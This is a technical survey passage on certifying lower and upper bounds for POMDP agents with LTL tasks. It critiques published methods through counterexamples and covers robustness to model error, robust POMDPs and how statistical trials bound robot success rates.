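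For a POMDP, the checker must also confirm that the finite model is a valid relaxation. It recomputes each belief with Bayes' rule and verifies that the belief equals the stated mixture of grid points. Where the program stopped exploring, the checker verifies the full-observability bound by applying the same inequality to the original states.

A certificate for a lower bound has to include a policy and show that it makes progress toward the goal. Reversing the inequality is not enough, because for an agent that waits forever the condition becomes $u \leq u$, which holds even for $u = 1$. One way to certify the bound is to supply a finite-state controller, identify the states from which it can no longer reach the goal, and solve the remaining equations in exact fractions.

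## Lower bounds built from situations where success is certain

The lower bounds in the previous section depend on the task being finished once the policy reaches its target. A task such as "always avoid the stairwell and keep returning to the charger" never finishes, so it needs another kind of bound. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu) builds one from winning supports, which are sets of possible states from which a single policy succeeds with probability one. If an agent's belief assigns probability 0.8 to a winning support, the agent can act as though its true state were in that support and succeed with probability at least 0.8. Bertrand and colleagues used this method to approximate safety values, and Zhou and colleagues use it for any task written in LTL.

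### Rewards that assume the agent can see its state

The work corrects an earlier method by Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their method turns an LTL task into a reward that an ordinary planner can maximise:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton that tracks the run's progress, and combine it with the POMDP.
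2. Ignore the observations and look for end components. These are sets of states in which an agent that sees its state can stay forever, moving from any state in the set to any other. If it can satisfy the task by staying there, call the states in the set success states.
3. Give a reward of 1 for reaching a success state, and end the run there.
4. Run a POMDP planner. Its best expected reward is supposed to equal the best probability of satisfying the formula.

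Step 2 causes a problem because different success states may need different actions, and the agent may not know which state it is in. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and c, in which the agent must visit $s_2$ or $s_3$ infinitely often. Playing c at the start leads to $s_2$ or $s_5$, and the agent can succeed from either by repeating a. Playing a leads to $s_0$ or $s_3$, which the agent cannot tell apart. In $s_0$ it needs to play c, but playing c in $s_3$ leads to a dead end. An agent that could see its state would alternate the two actions and succeed with probability one, so all four states count as success states. The reward therefore makes a and c look equally good at the start, although only c allows the agent to succeed with probability one. Zhou and colleagues call this the common policy issue.

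The error can be large even in a smaller case. A machine has two settings that its operator cannot tell apart. In one, the operator must always press the left button, and in the other, the right. A single wrong press destroys the machine. An operator who could see the setting would never fail, so both settings are success states and the method gives a success probability of 1. If the left-button setting has probability 0.6, the operator's best policy is to always press left, which succeeds with probability 0.6.

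Bouton and colleagues state as a theorem that, for every LTL formula, the best reward equals the best probability of satisfying the formula, and the best policies correspond one to one. The machine is a counterexample. The theorem also cannot hold because it would reduce almost-sure coBüchi success, which is undecidable, to almost-sure reachability, which is decidable.

The theorem still gives a valid upper bound. Under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. A run that satisfies the task therefore almost surely visits a success state, so the best probability of reaching one is an upper bound on the value. This requires the standard definition of success states, because Bouton and colleagues' definition, as worded, covers only the largest end components and can miss smaller ones inside them that satisfy the task. With the standard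 definition, an upper bound from their planner also holds for the LTL task, but a lower bound may be false.

The experiments could not reveal the error. Most of the tasks were to reach certain places while avoiding others, and such a task is complete once the agent has reached them. In another, the robot had to avoid ever picking up a bad rock, which it could do by standing still, whichever rocks were bad. On a grid task, the planner gave a lower bound of 0.904, and the results of 10,000 simulated runs were consistent with it.

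### Adding the task automaton

Zhou and colleagues instead use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It accepts a run if it visits its accepting states infinitely often, so every LTL task becomes a Büchi objective, for which almost-sure success is decidable. The automaton has an initial part, in which it only keeps track of the run, and an accepting part, in which each new state of the world determines its next move. It may need to jump from the initial part to the accepting part without reading any input. For the formula $F\,G\,b$, the jump is a guess that $b$ will hold from then on, and the automaton rejects the run if the guess is wrong.

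A state of the combined model, or product, is a pair $(s, q)$ of a world state and an automaton state. An ordinary action moves the world to some $s'$ with its usual probability, and the automaton moves from $q$ to the state determined by the labels of $s'$. A jump changes $q$ and leaves the world as it is. The agent decides when to jump, but it sees only the original observations, so it may be as uncertain of $q$ as it is of $s$. Its belief is therefore over pairs $(s, q)$, and a jump applies to every pair in the belief's support. If the support is $\{(s_1, q), (s_2, q)\}$, a jump to $q'$ changes it to $\{(s_1, q'), (s_2, q')\}$.

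Zhou and colleagues state that the best probability of satisfying the formula equals the best probability of Büchi success in the product. This equality can't preserve almost-sure success in general. If it did, an algorithm could decide almost-sure coBüchi success by building the product and deciding almost-sure Büchi success there.

The hidden switch from the previous section shows the problem. It turns on with probability one half at each step and then stays on. Suppose the agent sees nothing and the task is $F\,G\,\text{on}$. Every policy satisfies the formula with probability one, but in the product the agent must choose when to jump. If it jumps after $n$ steps, it succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and if it never jumps, it fails, so the value is still one but no policy attains it.

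The value itself can also fall in the product. Suppose a hidden coin toss leaves a lamp either red forever or green forever, and the formula is $F\,G\,\text{red} \vee F\,G\,\text{green}$. Every run satisfies it. A natural automaton for this formula has one jump that leads to acceptance only if the lamp stays red and another that does so only if it stays green. An agent that cannot see the lamp must choose the same jump in both cases, so its highest probability of success in the product is one half.

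Such losses can occur even in fully observed models if the automaton has to guess too early. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an example in which every run satisfies the task but the product gives a probability of only 2/3, because the automaton must choose between two outcomes one step before chance decides between them. The paper calls an automaton "good for MDPs" if no such loss occurs in any finite MDP. Limit-deterministic automata have this property under mild restrictions, according to *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A run of a finite MDP eventually settles in an end component. An agent that sees its state can wait for this before it jumps, but an agent that cannot see the lamp has no such opportunity, however long it waits.

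A deterministic automaton has no choices to resolve, so it preserves the success probability of every policy. Chatterjee and colleagues used a deterministic parity automaton for robot tasks in 2014. The product then has a parity objective, and almost-sure success is decidable only for agents with finite memory. Zhou and colleagues' automaton gives a decidable objective but can miss successful policies.

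Their lower bound survives because the product can only underestimate success. As Schewe and colleagues point out for MDPs, accepting runs of the automaton occur only on words that satisfy the task. The same argument works for a POMDP. A policy $\pi^\times$ for the product chooses its jumps from past actions and observations, so the agent can keep track of them in memory and carry out only the ordinary actions. This gives a policy $\pi$ for the original model with

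$$P^{\pi}(\varphi) \;\geq\; P^{\pi^\times}(\text{infinitely many accepting states})$$

Any lower bound on the right-hand side is therefore also a lower bound for the LTL task, but an upper bound on the product's value need not be an upper bound for the task. In the lamp example, one half is a correct upper bound for the product, while the task's true value is one.

### The largest winning part of a belief

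Suppose the support of belief $b$ contains a winning support $\Theta$, and $\sigma$ is a policy that succeeds from every state in $\Theta$ with probability one. Then

$$P^{\sigma}_b(\Phi) = \sum_q b(q)\, P^{\sigma}_q(\Phi) \;\geq\; \sum_{q \in \Theta} b(q) = b(\Theta)$$

The agent can choose which winning support $\Theta$ to assume its state is in, so the best lower bound it can get this way is the largest value of $b(\Theta)$. The bound still holds when we count the states outside $\Theta$ as failures, even though $\sigma$ may succeed from some of them.

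In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the agent may be in $s_3$, $s_4$, $s_5$ or $s_6$. It can win from $s_3$ and $s_4$ by playing a, and from $s_6$ by playing c. If the four states have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the winning support $\{s_3, s_4\}$ has probability 0.5 and $\{s_6\}$ has probability 0.4, so the certified bound is 0.5, the larger of the two. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.9, but the agent would then need to play a in $s_3$ and c in $s_6$ without knowing which state it is in. The machine with two settings shows that the sum can fail as a lower bound, since its two winning supports have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, but no policy succeeds with probability above 0.6.

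Junges and colleagues prove that if one policy wins from one support and another policy wins from a different support, a single policy wins from both. The agent always knows its current support and can use it to choose between the policies. This lemma does not justify the addition, because the agent does not know which part of its current support contains the true state.

Adding the probabilities is correct if the agent can find out which part it is in without losing its chance of success. Fijalkow and colleagues' split rule adds them for this reason. Zhou and colleagues account for learning by letting the agent act before it bets. In another of their examples, the only winning support has probability 0.1 under the agent's belief, so an immediate bet is poor, but after one more action that support has probability 0.73.

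If the agent follows policy $\sigma$ and bets at a time $\tau$ that may depend on what it has observed, the general bound is

$$\mathrm{val}(b_0) \;\geq\; \sup_{\sigma,\,\tau}\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\Big[\max_{\Theta}\, b_\tau(\Theta)\Big]$$

where $\Theta$ ranges over the winning supports inside the support of $b_\tau$, and the maximum is zero if there are none.

In the episodic Tiger problem, the agent can win if it knows where the tiger is, so "left" and "right" are each winning supports, but the set containing both is not. The bound is 0.5 at the start. Once one side has a lead of $k$, the bound is $p_k$, the probability that the tiger is on the leading side. As the agent waits for larger leads, the bound approaches the true value, which is one. Zhou and colleagues state their theorem with a maximum, but the formula needs a supremum because the Tiger problem has no best time to bet.

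In this problem, the probability of success when the agent bets also differs from the guarantee before the run. Suppose the agent always listens exactly twice. The two sounds agree with probability 0.745, and the agent's bet then succeeds with probability 0.970. If they disagree, the bet succeeds with probability 0.5. The guarantee before the run is the weighted average of the two success probabilities, 0.85. If an operator reads 0.970 from a log, that guarantee applies only to the logged history, and the guarantee for the next mission is still 0.85.

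For every reachability problem, the bound can come arbitrarily close to the value. The agent follows a good policy for $k$ steps and then bets that it has already reached the target. The probability that this bet is correct is the policy's probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps. The bound also approaches the value for safety and coBüchi objectives.

For Büchi objectives it can fail completely. Consider the repeated Tiger game, changed so that opening the tiger's door ends the game. The task is to open the safe door infinitely often. With the growing leads of the earlier version, an agent succeeds with probability

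$$0.850 \cdot 0.970 \cdot 0.995 \cdot 0.999 \cdots \approx 0.819$$

The agent can bring its probability of success as close to one as it likes by starting with a larger lead, so the value is one. Yet no belief support is winning. Even if the agent knows where the tiger is now, it must open a door in later rounds after finitely many sounds, each time with some risk. The belief-mass bound is therefore zero at every belief. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some success "cannot be certified by any belief-support policy", and in this game none of it can be. Finite-state controllers do no better, for the same reason as in the earlier version.

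### A faulty shortcut in the search

To find winning supports, Zhou and colleagues keep only the belief supports that contain at least one success state. Among these, they look for end components of the belief-support model, where the agent can remain forever. Their algorithm accepts an end component at once if one of its supports consists entirely of accepting states. Otherwise, it examines every pair of a true state and a support, and accepts the component only if the agent can succeed from all of them.

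Unlike the full test, the shortcut is unsound. Suppose a robot is in room A or room B, which look alike, and must keep returning to its charger. Pressing a button takes it to the charger with probability one half in room A and does nothing in room B. After each visit, the charger sends the robot to A or B at random. Each room also has a door, which leads from B to A but from A to a pit. A robot that can tell which room it is in can succeed with probability one by pressing the button in A and taking the door in B.

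If the robot cannot tell which room it is in, it can be certain of avoiding the pit only by pressing the button. The supports {A, B} and {charger} then lead to each other and form an end component. The charger is an accepting state, so the shortcut certifies both supports. But the charger eventually sends the robot to room B, where it presses the button forever. A robot that only presses the button therefore succeeds with probability zero, although the algorithm has certified success with probability one.

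The published proof assumes that the robot will visit every support in the component infinitely often. This is the same mistake as assuming that a scanner that never fires in cell B will eventually fire. Running the full test every time fixes the error. The test rejects this component because room B has no allowed path to the charger.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that the agent can win with a fixed action for each support. They cite a lemma from *Randomness for Free* (2010), which shows that for every randomised policy in a POMDP, some deterministic policy does at least as well. But that deterministic policy may depend on the whole history. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms that look alike. Pushing the door gets it out of room 2 with probability one half but does nothing in room 1, and crossing takes it to the other room. Its support stays {1, 2} until it gets out, so a policy with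 a fixed action for each support must either always push, which leaves the robot stuck if it starts in room 1, or always cross, which never gets it out. If the robot alternates or chooses at random, it gets out with probability one. An engineer should therefore install the randomised policy or one with memory beyond the support.

### Planning towards a good bet

To decide how to act before betting, Zhou and colleagues adapt a planner called POMCP, short for partially observable Monte Carlo planning. Like the shielded planner described earlier, POMCP represents the belief by particles. It simulates possible futures from them and stores these in a tree, with one node for each history of actions and observations. At a node with history $h$, a simulation chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

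$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

Here $V(ha)$ is the average result of choosing $a$ so far, $N$ counts visits, and the constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions.

The adapted planner stores the belief support at each node and adds one extra action for each winning support inside it. This action bets immediately on that support and returns 1 if the simulated state lies in it and 0 otherwise, so its average result estimates the support's probability. A simulation also returns 1 if the whole belief support is winning, and 0 if it reaches the depth limit first. The planner can then compare an immediate bet with further actions that might lead to a better one.

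The planner computes each support from the history of actions and observations instead of from the particles, so a missing particle cannot make a losing support look like a winning one, which could happen with the shielded planner. When the agent decides to bet, it stops planning and switches to the verified policy for the chosen support. If it later makes an observation that would be impossible from that support, it knows it has lost the bet and can start planning again. The bound does not count anything the agent gains after that.

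Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem in which the agent must avoid $s_2$ and $s_7$ and visit $s_3$ or $s_8$ infinitely often. The only certified winning support is $\{s_8\}$, where the agent can win by alternating right and down. In the reported run, the agent moves right, down, down, left and down. It then assigns probability 0.2 to $s_7$ and 0.8 to $s_8$, and acts as if it were in $s_8$, which certifies a success probability of 0.8.

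Bouton and colleagues' method predicts 1 for the same problem but achieves 0. It treats $s_3$ as a success state and ends the search there. The agent would have to move left later, but none of the method's stored plans includes this move. The prediction of 1 is still a valid upper bound, so the two methods together bound the value between 0.8 and 1.

Zhou and colleagues also report that deterministic controllers with a single memory state have no chance of success. This is weak evidence about finite-state controllers in general, because a controller with seven memory states could carry out the reported run, which is five fixed moves followed by two that alternate.

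The program's output contains several numbers close to 0.8, but not all of them are proved bounds.

| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 0.800 | Bayes' rule applied to the model |
| 0.797 | the planner's average over simulations just before the bet |
| 0.792 | the share of particles in $s_8$, 792 out of 1,000 |
| 0.766 | the planner's average at the start of the run |

The certified bound is 0.800. With 1,000 independent particles, the share in $s_8$ typically differs from the true probability by about 0.013, so another run could easily have given 0.81, which would be a false lower bound. The planner's choices also change as the tree grows, so its averages mix the results of many policies and do not give the success probability of the policy the agent finally follows. An engineer can turn such an estimate into a proof by computing the beliefs exactly, or by extracting a finite-state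 controller and checking it.

Even the exact number depends on the transition probabilities in the model. If the last move really led to $s_7$ with probability 0.3, the guarantee would fall to 0.7. The claim that $\{s_8\}$ is a winning support would not change, because it depends only on which transitions are possible.

### Results on larger models

In the main experiments, the planner ran 30,000 simulations per step, with a depth limit of 200 steps, or 250 on the largest grid. On the grids, the robot can move left, right or down, and each move fails with probability 0.2. All three tasks in the table also require the robot to avoid traps forever.

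| Grid | Reach goal 1 | Reach goal 1 after every visit to goal 2 | Visit goal 1 infinitely often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.726 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.272 | 1.000 | 0.308 |
| 120 × 120 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.058 |

The middle task is the easiest, because a robot that never visits goal 2 only has to avoid the traps. The planner needed about a quarter of a second for it on every grid, which suggests that the robot's starting support was already winning.

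The other two columns cannot both be close to the true values. A robot that visits goal 1 infinitely often has also reached it once, so the best probability in the first column must be at least as high as in the last. On all four grids, the reported number is lower. Zhou and colleagues explain that the automaton for reaching goal 1 has three states instead of two, which makes the product larger and the search harder. (Their sentence about the two tasks states the implication backwards.)

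On the 50 × 50 grid, the lower bound is 0.334 for reaching goal 1 once and 0.530 for visiting it infinitely often. These bounds are consistent, since both can be below the true values. But they show that the planner missed better policies for reaching the goal once. A policy that visits goal 1 infinitely often with probability 0.530 also reaches it once with at least that probability, so an engineer could use that policy to raise the first bound from 0.334 to 0.530 without further search.

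The zero on the largest grid also does not show that the task is impossible. A robot crossing this grid from one corner to the opposite one needs 238 successful moves, which take about 298 steps on average, but a simulation counts as a failure if it has not succeeded after 250 steps. The results drop similarly for a robot that must find a good rock and stay with it, from 0.455 on a 5 × 5 grid to 0.003 on a 7 × 7 grid. Both versions have two rocks and no deadline, so a longer walk alone should hardly matter, and the search is the more likely cause.

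Results on the smaller hallway models were more even. When a robot with an unreliable wall sensor had to reach a location and stay there, the reported probabilities of success were 0.707 in one building and 0.464 in a larger one. When it had to reach one location and always avoid another, the probabilities were 0.254 and 0.247.

The search for winning supports remained fast on large models. On the largest product, which had 43,200 states, the search took 191 seconds on one processor thread and the planner took another 183 seconds. These times were measured with the faulty shortcut, so a corrected version might be slower. The fault does not affect the toy result, because the only winning support there contains a single state.

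### What besides almost-sure success can be certified

Zhou and colleagues justify their approach by claiming that "almost-sure satisfaction is the only certifiable property" for POMDPs with LTL tasks. The claim is fair for one kind of question, whether any policy can meet a Büchi objective. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (2009) describes the contrast between positive and almost-sure success for blind agents, and Chadha and colleagues later showed that the almost-sure question is PSPACE-complete for these agents.

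Chatterjee and colleagues noted in 2011 that the reverse holds for coBüchi objectives. The hallway task of reaching a location and staying there is a coBüchi task. Zhou and colleagues can apply a decidable test to it because their product replaces the coBüchi objective with a Büchi objective. That test would miss the policy that succeeds almost surely with the hidden switch.

The claim also conflicts with two results from earlier sections. An algorithm can compute the exact success probability of a given finite-state controller, and every true strict lower bound on a reachability value has a certificate.

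Undecidability also applies to a class of models, not to a single one. Zhou and colleagues call it undecidable whether the agent in their first example has a positive chance of success when it may be in $s_0$ or $s_3$. But that example is one small model, so the question has a definite answer, which someone may be able to prove. Their bound of 0.8 in the toy problem is another certified claim about success with a probability below one.

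## Evidence from estimated models and trial runs

Engineers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities of a POMDP from data, sensor specifications or expert judgement, so a bound that is correct for the model may be false for the robot. To address this, they can prove the guarantee for every model that is plausible given the data, or test the finished agent and draw statistical conclusions from the results.

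### How far a small error can spread

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states and observations is within $\delta$ of the true one. Imagine running the same policy in the model and in the world side by side. At each step we can pair up the random outcomes so that the two runs stay identical with probability at least $1-\delta$, and while they are identical the policy chooses the same actions in both. The runs therefore differ within $n$ steps with probability at most $n\delta$, so for any task with a deadline of $n$ steps

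$$\left|P^{\sigma}_{\text{model}}(\Phi) - P^{\sigma}_{\text{true}}(\Phi)\right| \leq n\delta$$

If a controller succeeds within 100 steps with probability 0.99 in the model and $\delta$ is 0.001, its true success probability is at least 0.89. This bound holds for any policy, regardless of its memory, but getting $\delta$ that small requires a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.8 million observations are enough to estimate a single probability to within 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, and the engineer needs such an estimate for every state and action.

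Without a deadline, $n\delta$ grows without limit and a certificate can become worthless. Suppose a model omits a 0.0001 chance per step that a robot falls down the stairs. The robot is certified safe forever under this model, but the real robot survives 10,000 steps with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$ and survives forever with probability zero. By contrast, if the model includes a wheel slip but gives it probability 0.1 when the true value is 0.2, a finite-state controller that reaches its goal with probability one in the model also does so on the real robot.

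An error of the second kind can still change a success probability that is below one. Suppose that in the model, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the task in success and the same chance of ending it in failure, so the agent succeeds half the time. If the true chance of failure is three in a million, the agent succeeds only a quarter of the time, although $\delta$ is just two in a million.

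For tasks without a deadline, relative errors are therefore more informative. Consider the Markov chain of a finite-state controller and its world, and let $N$ be the number of joint states in which the outcome is still open. The success probability is a ratio of two sums, in which every term is a product of $N$ transition probabilities. If each true probability is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ times the model's, the probabilities of success and failure each change by a factor of at most

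$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{N}$$

With $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the factor is 1.22, so a failure probability of 0.01 in the model is at most 0.0122 in the world.

### How much sensor error a controller can tolerate

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes a finite-state controller and the largest loss an engineer will accept. It finds the largest $\delta$ by which every observation probability may be wrong without exceeding that loss. Because the worst-case value can only fall as $\delta$ grows, the algorithm can find this limit by repeatedly halving an interval.

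| Acceptable loss of reward | Tiger problem | Deciding when to feed a baby | Collecting rocks on a 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0268 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.1405 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 0.2622 | any error |

In the Tiger problem, if listening is right with probability 0.835 instead of 0.85, the discounted reward of the policy that waits for a lead of two falls by a quarter, from 19.4 to 14.5, because opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100. The policy's success probability falls only from 0.970 to 0.962. An engineer should therefore run the analysis on the quantity that the guarantee is about. The method also handles undiscounted tasks with a deadline, so if the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the value is the probability of success.

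The analysis never allows an observation that is impossible under the model. If the model rules out false GPS fixes, the analysis does too, however large $\delta$ is, so it cannot measure the effect of an error that the model omits.

Kraske and colleagues distinguish sensor errors that stay fixed from errors that can change with the history. In a small rover task with $\delta = 0.1$, the worst-case value was 0.852 for fixed errors and 0.847 for changing ones. Changing errors are easier to analyse because the worst case can be computed separately for each memory state of the controller. Analysing them took 31 minutes on a Markov chain with 1.5 million states, while analysing fixed errors took three and a half hours on a rock-collecting model with 6,273 states.

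### Guarantees for a whole set of models

A robust POMDP replaces each uncertain probability with a set of possible values, often an interval. For the fully observed case, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a set that contains all transition probabilities consistent with a historical dataset. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models, a worst-case guarantee for policy $\sigma$ has the form

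$$\inf_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P^{\sigma}_{M}(\Phi) \geq p$$

If the true model is in $\mathcal{M}$, the policy succeeds with probability at least $p$. If it is not, the guarantee says nothing.

The best worst-case guarantee can be much lower than the value of any model in the set. In the earlier example of a machine with two hidden settings, the operator must always press left in one setting and always press right in the other. If we treat the settings as two candidate models, each has a value of one, because an operator who knows the setting can always succeed. But an operator who always presses left succeeds with probability zero in the worst case. Tossing a coin once and then always pressing the chosen button guarantees success with probability one half.

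Randomising can therefore improve a worst-case guarantee, although it never raises the value of a single POMDP. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that with $n$ candidate models and a deadline, choosing at random among $n$ deterministic policies at the start is enough. If the engineer can give each candidate a probability, the set becomes a single POMDP, as with the robot's unknown payload, and its value is only an average over the candidates.

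Guarantees also depend on whether an unknown probability is fixed or can change. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a delivery drone that drifts with an unknown but fixed probability because of a dented rotor blade, and with a changing probability because of wind. In one of their models, the agent can guarantee a reward of $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ if the unknown probabilities are fixed, but only $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ if they can change. For fully observed models with a deadline or discounting, the two guarantees are equal if the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the rest. They can differ in a POMDP because the agent's choices depend on memory, and the worst-case probabilities can change along with those choices. A guarantee for changing probabilities also covers fixed ones, so it is the cautious choice when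 an engineer doesn't know which kind applies.

Robust models treat the unknown probabilities as the moves of an imaginary opponent, called nature. A second assumption, about whether nature moves before or after the agent, can make a larger difference. In another example from the same paper, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature moves first, but only 30 if nature can respond to the agent's action. A dented blade cannot respond in this way, so the lower figure may be needlessly pessimistic.

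Success with probability one depends on whether an interval includes zero. In the task with two cells that look alike, suppose the scanner reveals the cell with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. The agent succeeds with probability one, even if this probability keeps changing, because every scan has at least a 0.001 chance of working. If the interval starts at zero, the set includes a model with a scanner that never works, and the agent may scan forever.

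*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust POMDPs are equivalent to games between two partially informed players. The proof assumes that the sets of distributions are polytopes, such as intervals, and that nature can choose separately for each state and action. Existing results about games then settle most of the decidability questions. Almost-sure safety is EXPTIME-complete, and so is almost-sure reachability if nature sees the true state. If nature also has only partial information, it is not known whether almost-sure reachability is decidable. No algorithm can decide whether some policy guarantees a success probability above a given threshold, even for ordinary POMDPs.

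### Algorithms for uncertain models

As with ordinary POMDPs, checking a given controller is much easier than finding the best one. If the probabilities are given as intervals, the controller and the world together form a Markov chain with intervals on its transitions. A program can compute the worst case by repeatedly choosing the least favourable probabilities for each pair of world state and memory state. This allows the probabilities for the same world state to differ between memory states, so the result may be pessimistic, but it is still a valid bound.

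In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) use this check to search for a controller. They train a recurrent neural network on one model from the set, extract a finite-state controller and compute its worst-case cost. They then choose a model on which this controller does badly and train the network further on that model. In an aircraft task, the probabilities that the pilot responds and that the intruder changes direction each lay between 0.6 and 0.8. The best controller from 20 runs had a worst-case expected cost of 102.0, compared with 116.0 for an earlier method. An agent that could see the true state would still have a worst-case cost of 94.2, so the lowest worst-case cost the real agent could achieve is between 94.2 and 102.0. On a task of intercepting another robot, the earlier method did better when it used three memory states.

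Other algorithms start from a finite list of models. The method in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses PAYNT to find the worst model for the current controller, adjusts the controller to do better on that model, and repeats. PAYNT examines models with shared transitions together, so the method could handle a set of about 131,000 models.

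One of their experiments shows why it matters which models are on the list. A robot had to avoid obstacles in about 12,000 possible layouts. The researchers optimised a controller for ten of these, and its worst reward was −149 on those ten and −220 on the full set. A controller optimised for the full set achieved a worst reward of −206. The −149 was a correct guarantee for the ten layouts but not for the others. On two of the smaller benchmarks, simpler methods did slightly better than the new one.

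Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, note that lists of models also arise when experts disagree, and give an exact algorithm for tasks with a deadline. Brice and colleagues' algorithm is much faster, cutting the time on a navigation task with 48 states and two steps from 304 seconds to 0.02. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. The deadline is still a severe limit, since the longest they handled was seven steps.

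### What trials of the real agent can show

Trials need no model of the world. The tester has to be able to tell whether each run succeeded, even if the agent cannot. Suppose all $n$ trials succeed. If the true success probability is $p$, this happens with probability $p^n$. Rejecting every $p$ for which $p^n$ is below 0.05 gives a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

| Required success probability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
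|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the number of trials and the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose a tester plans 59 trials but extends the series to 93 if there is one failure. If the true success probability is 0.95, the tester will wrongly conclude that it is higher 7.5 per cent of the time, which exceeds the intended limit of 5 per cent.

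The formula also assumes independent trials. If the lighting in a room determines whether a robot succeeds, 59 runs in that room on one afternoon count as one trial.

A team must fix the policy before the trials start. Suppose it gives 20 policies 59 trials each, and every policy has a true success probability of 0.95. The chance that at least one policy succeeds in all 59 trials is 63 per cent, so the team cannot select such a policy and apply the formula as if it were the only candidate. The team should run new trials of the policy it selects, and run them again if it later retrains the policy.

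Conditions must also stay the same. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this explicit by defining a distribution over environments that can differ in objects, lighting, table textures and starting positions. The trials are independent samples from this distribution, and the confidence interval is for average performance over it. A robot with an average success rate of 0.99 may still fail every time in a kind of room that makes up 1 per cent of the distribution.

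Finally, because each trial must end, trials can support a claim that a robot stays safe for an hour or returns to its charger ten times, but they cannot confirm that it will stay safe or keep returning forever.

### How researchers evaluate robot policies

Published evaluations are often too small to support strong guarantees. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two policies for a pancake task, one with 15 successes in 18 trials and the other with 11 in 17. With a uniform prior over success rates, it estimates a probability of 0.11 that the second policy has the higher true success rate. The first policy's observed success rate is 83 per cent, but its exact 95 per cent lower bound is only 62 per cent.

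*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses ten trials per task and gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.72 to 1.00 for ten successes out of ten. This Wilson interval is approximate; an exact two-sided interval would start at 0.69. Each trial generates and trains a new policy, so the interval describes how often the method produces a successful policy, not how reliably any one policy works.

Simulation makes larger samples practical. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) runs 300 episodes per task on one benchmark, 500 per group of ten tasks on another and 50 per task on a third. It estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, or drawing new samples from the recorded outcomes. This method fails when all 50 episodes of a task succeed, because every new sample then contains only successes and the interval has zero width. The exact lower bound on the success rate for 50 successes out of 50 is 0.94.

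In the real-world trials in *Memory Without Curation* (2026), an operator resets and randomises the scene before each run, which makes it more plausible that the runs are independent. The paper reports a full probability distribution for the success rate, again starting from a uniform prior. It also pools results across tasks, and notes that this treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable. A pooled rate of 90 per cent could come from ten equally reliable tasks, or from nine that always succeed and one that always fails.

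For a guarantee, a lower bound on the success rate is more useful than an interval around the average. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses lower bounds that underestimate the true success rate as little as possible at a chosen confidence level, and sets the number of trials in advance so that the bound is tight enough.

### Failure rates too low to test

Trials become impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation is about one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of running for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $\lambda$ is below one per billion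 hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered running several programs written by separate teams, so that the system fails only if they fail together. Multiplying the programs' small failure probabilities would give an extremely small probability of joint failure, but only if the failures were independent. Experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and showing that joint failures are this rare would take as much testing as before.

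One reply is that testing is not the only evidence. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo combine a record of failure-free operation with evidence that the software has no faults at all, such as a proof. Suppose an analyst initially gives probability $\theta$ to a failure rate of zero and assumes nothing about how the remaining probability is distributed. In the worst case, all of it lies just above $\lambda$. After $T$ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a probability of at least

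$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda T}}$$

that the failure rate is no higher than $\lambda$. With $\theta = 0.9$, the analyst needs about 750 million hours to reach 95 per cent confidence in a rate of one in a billion, a quarter of the earlier figure. With $\theta = 0.95$ no testing is necessary, but all the confidence then comes from the analyst's trust in the proof.

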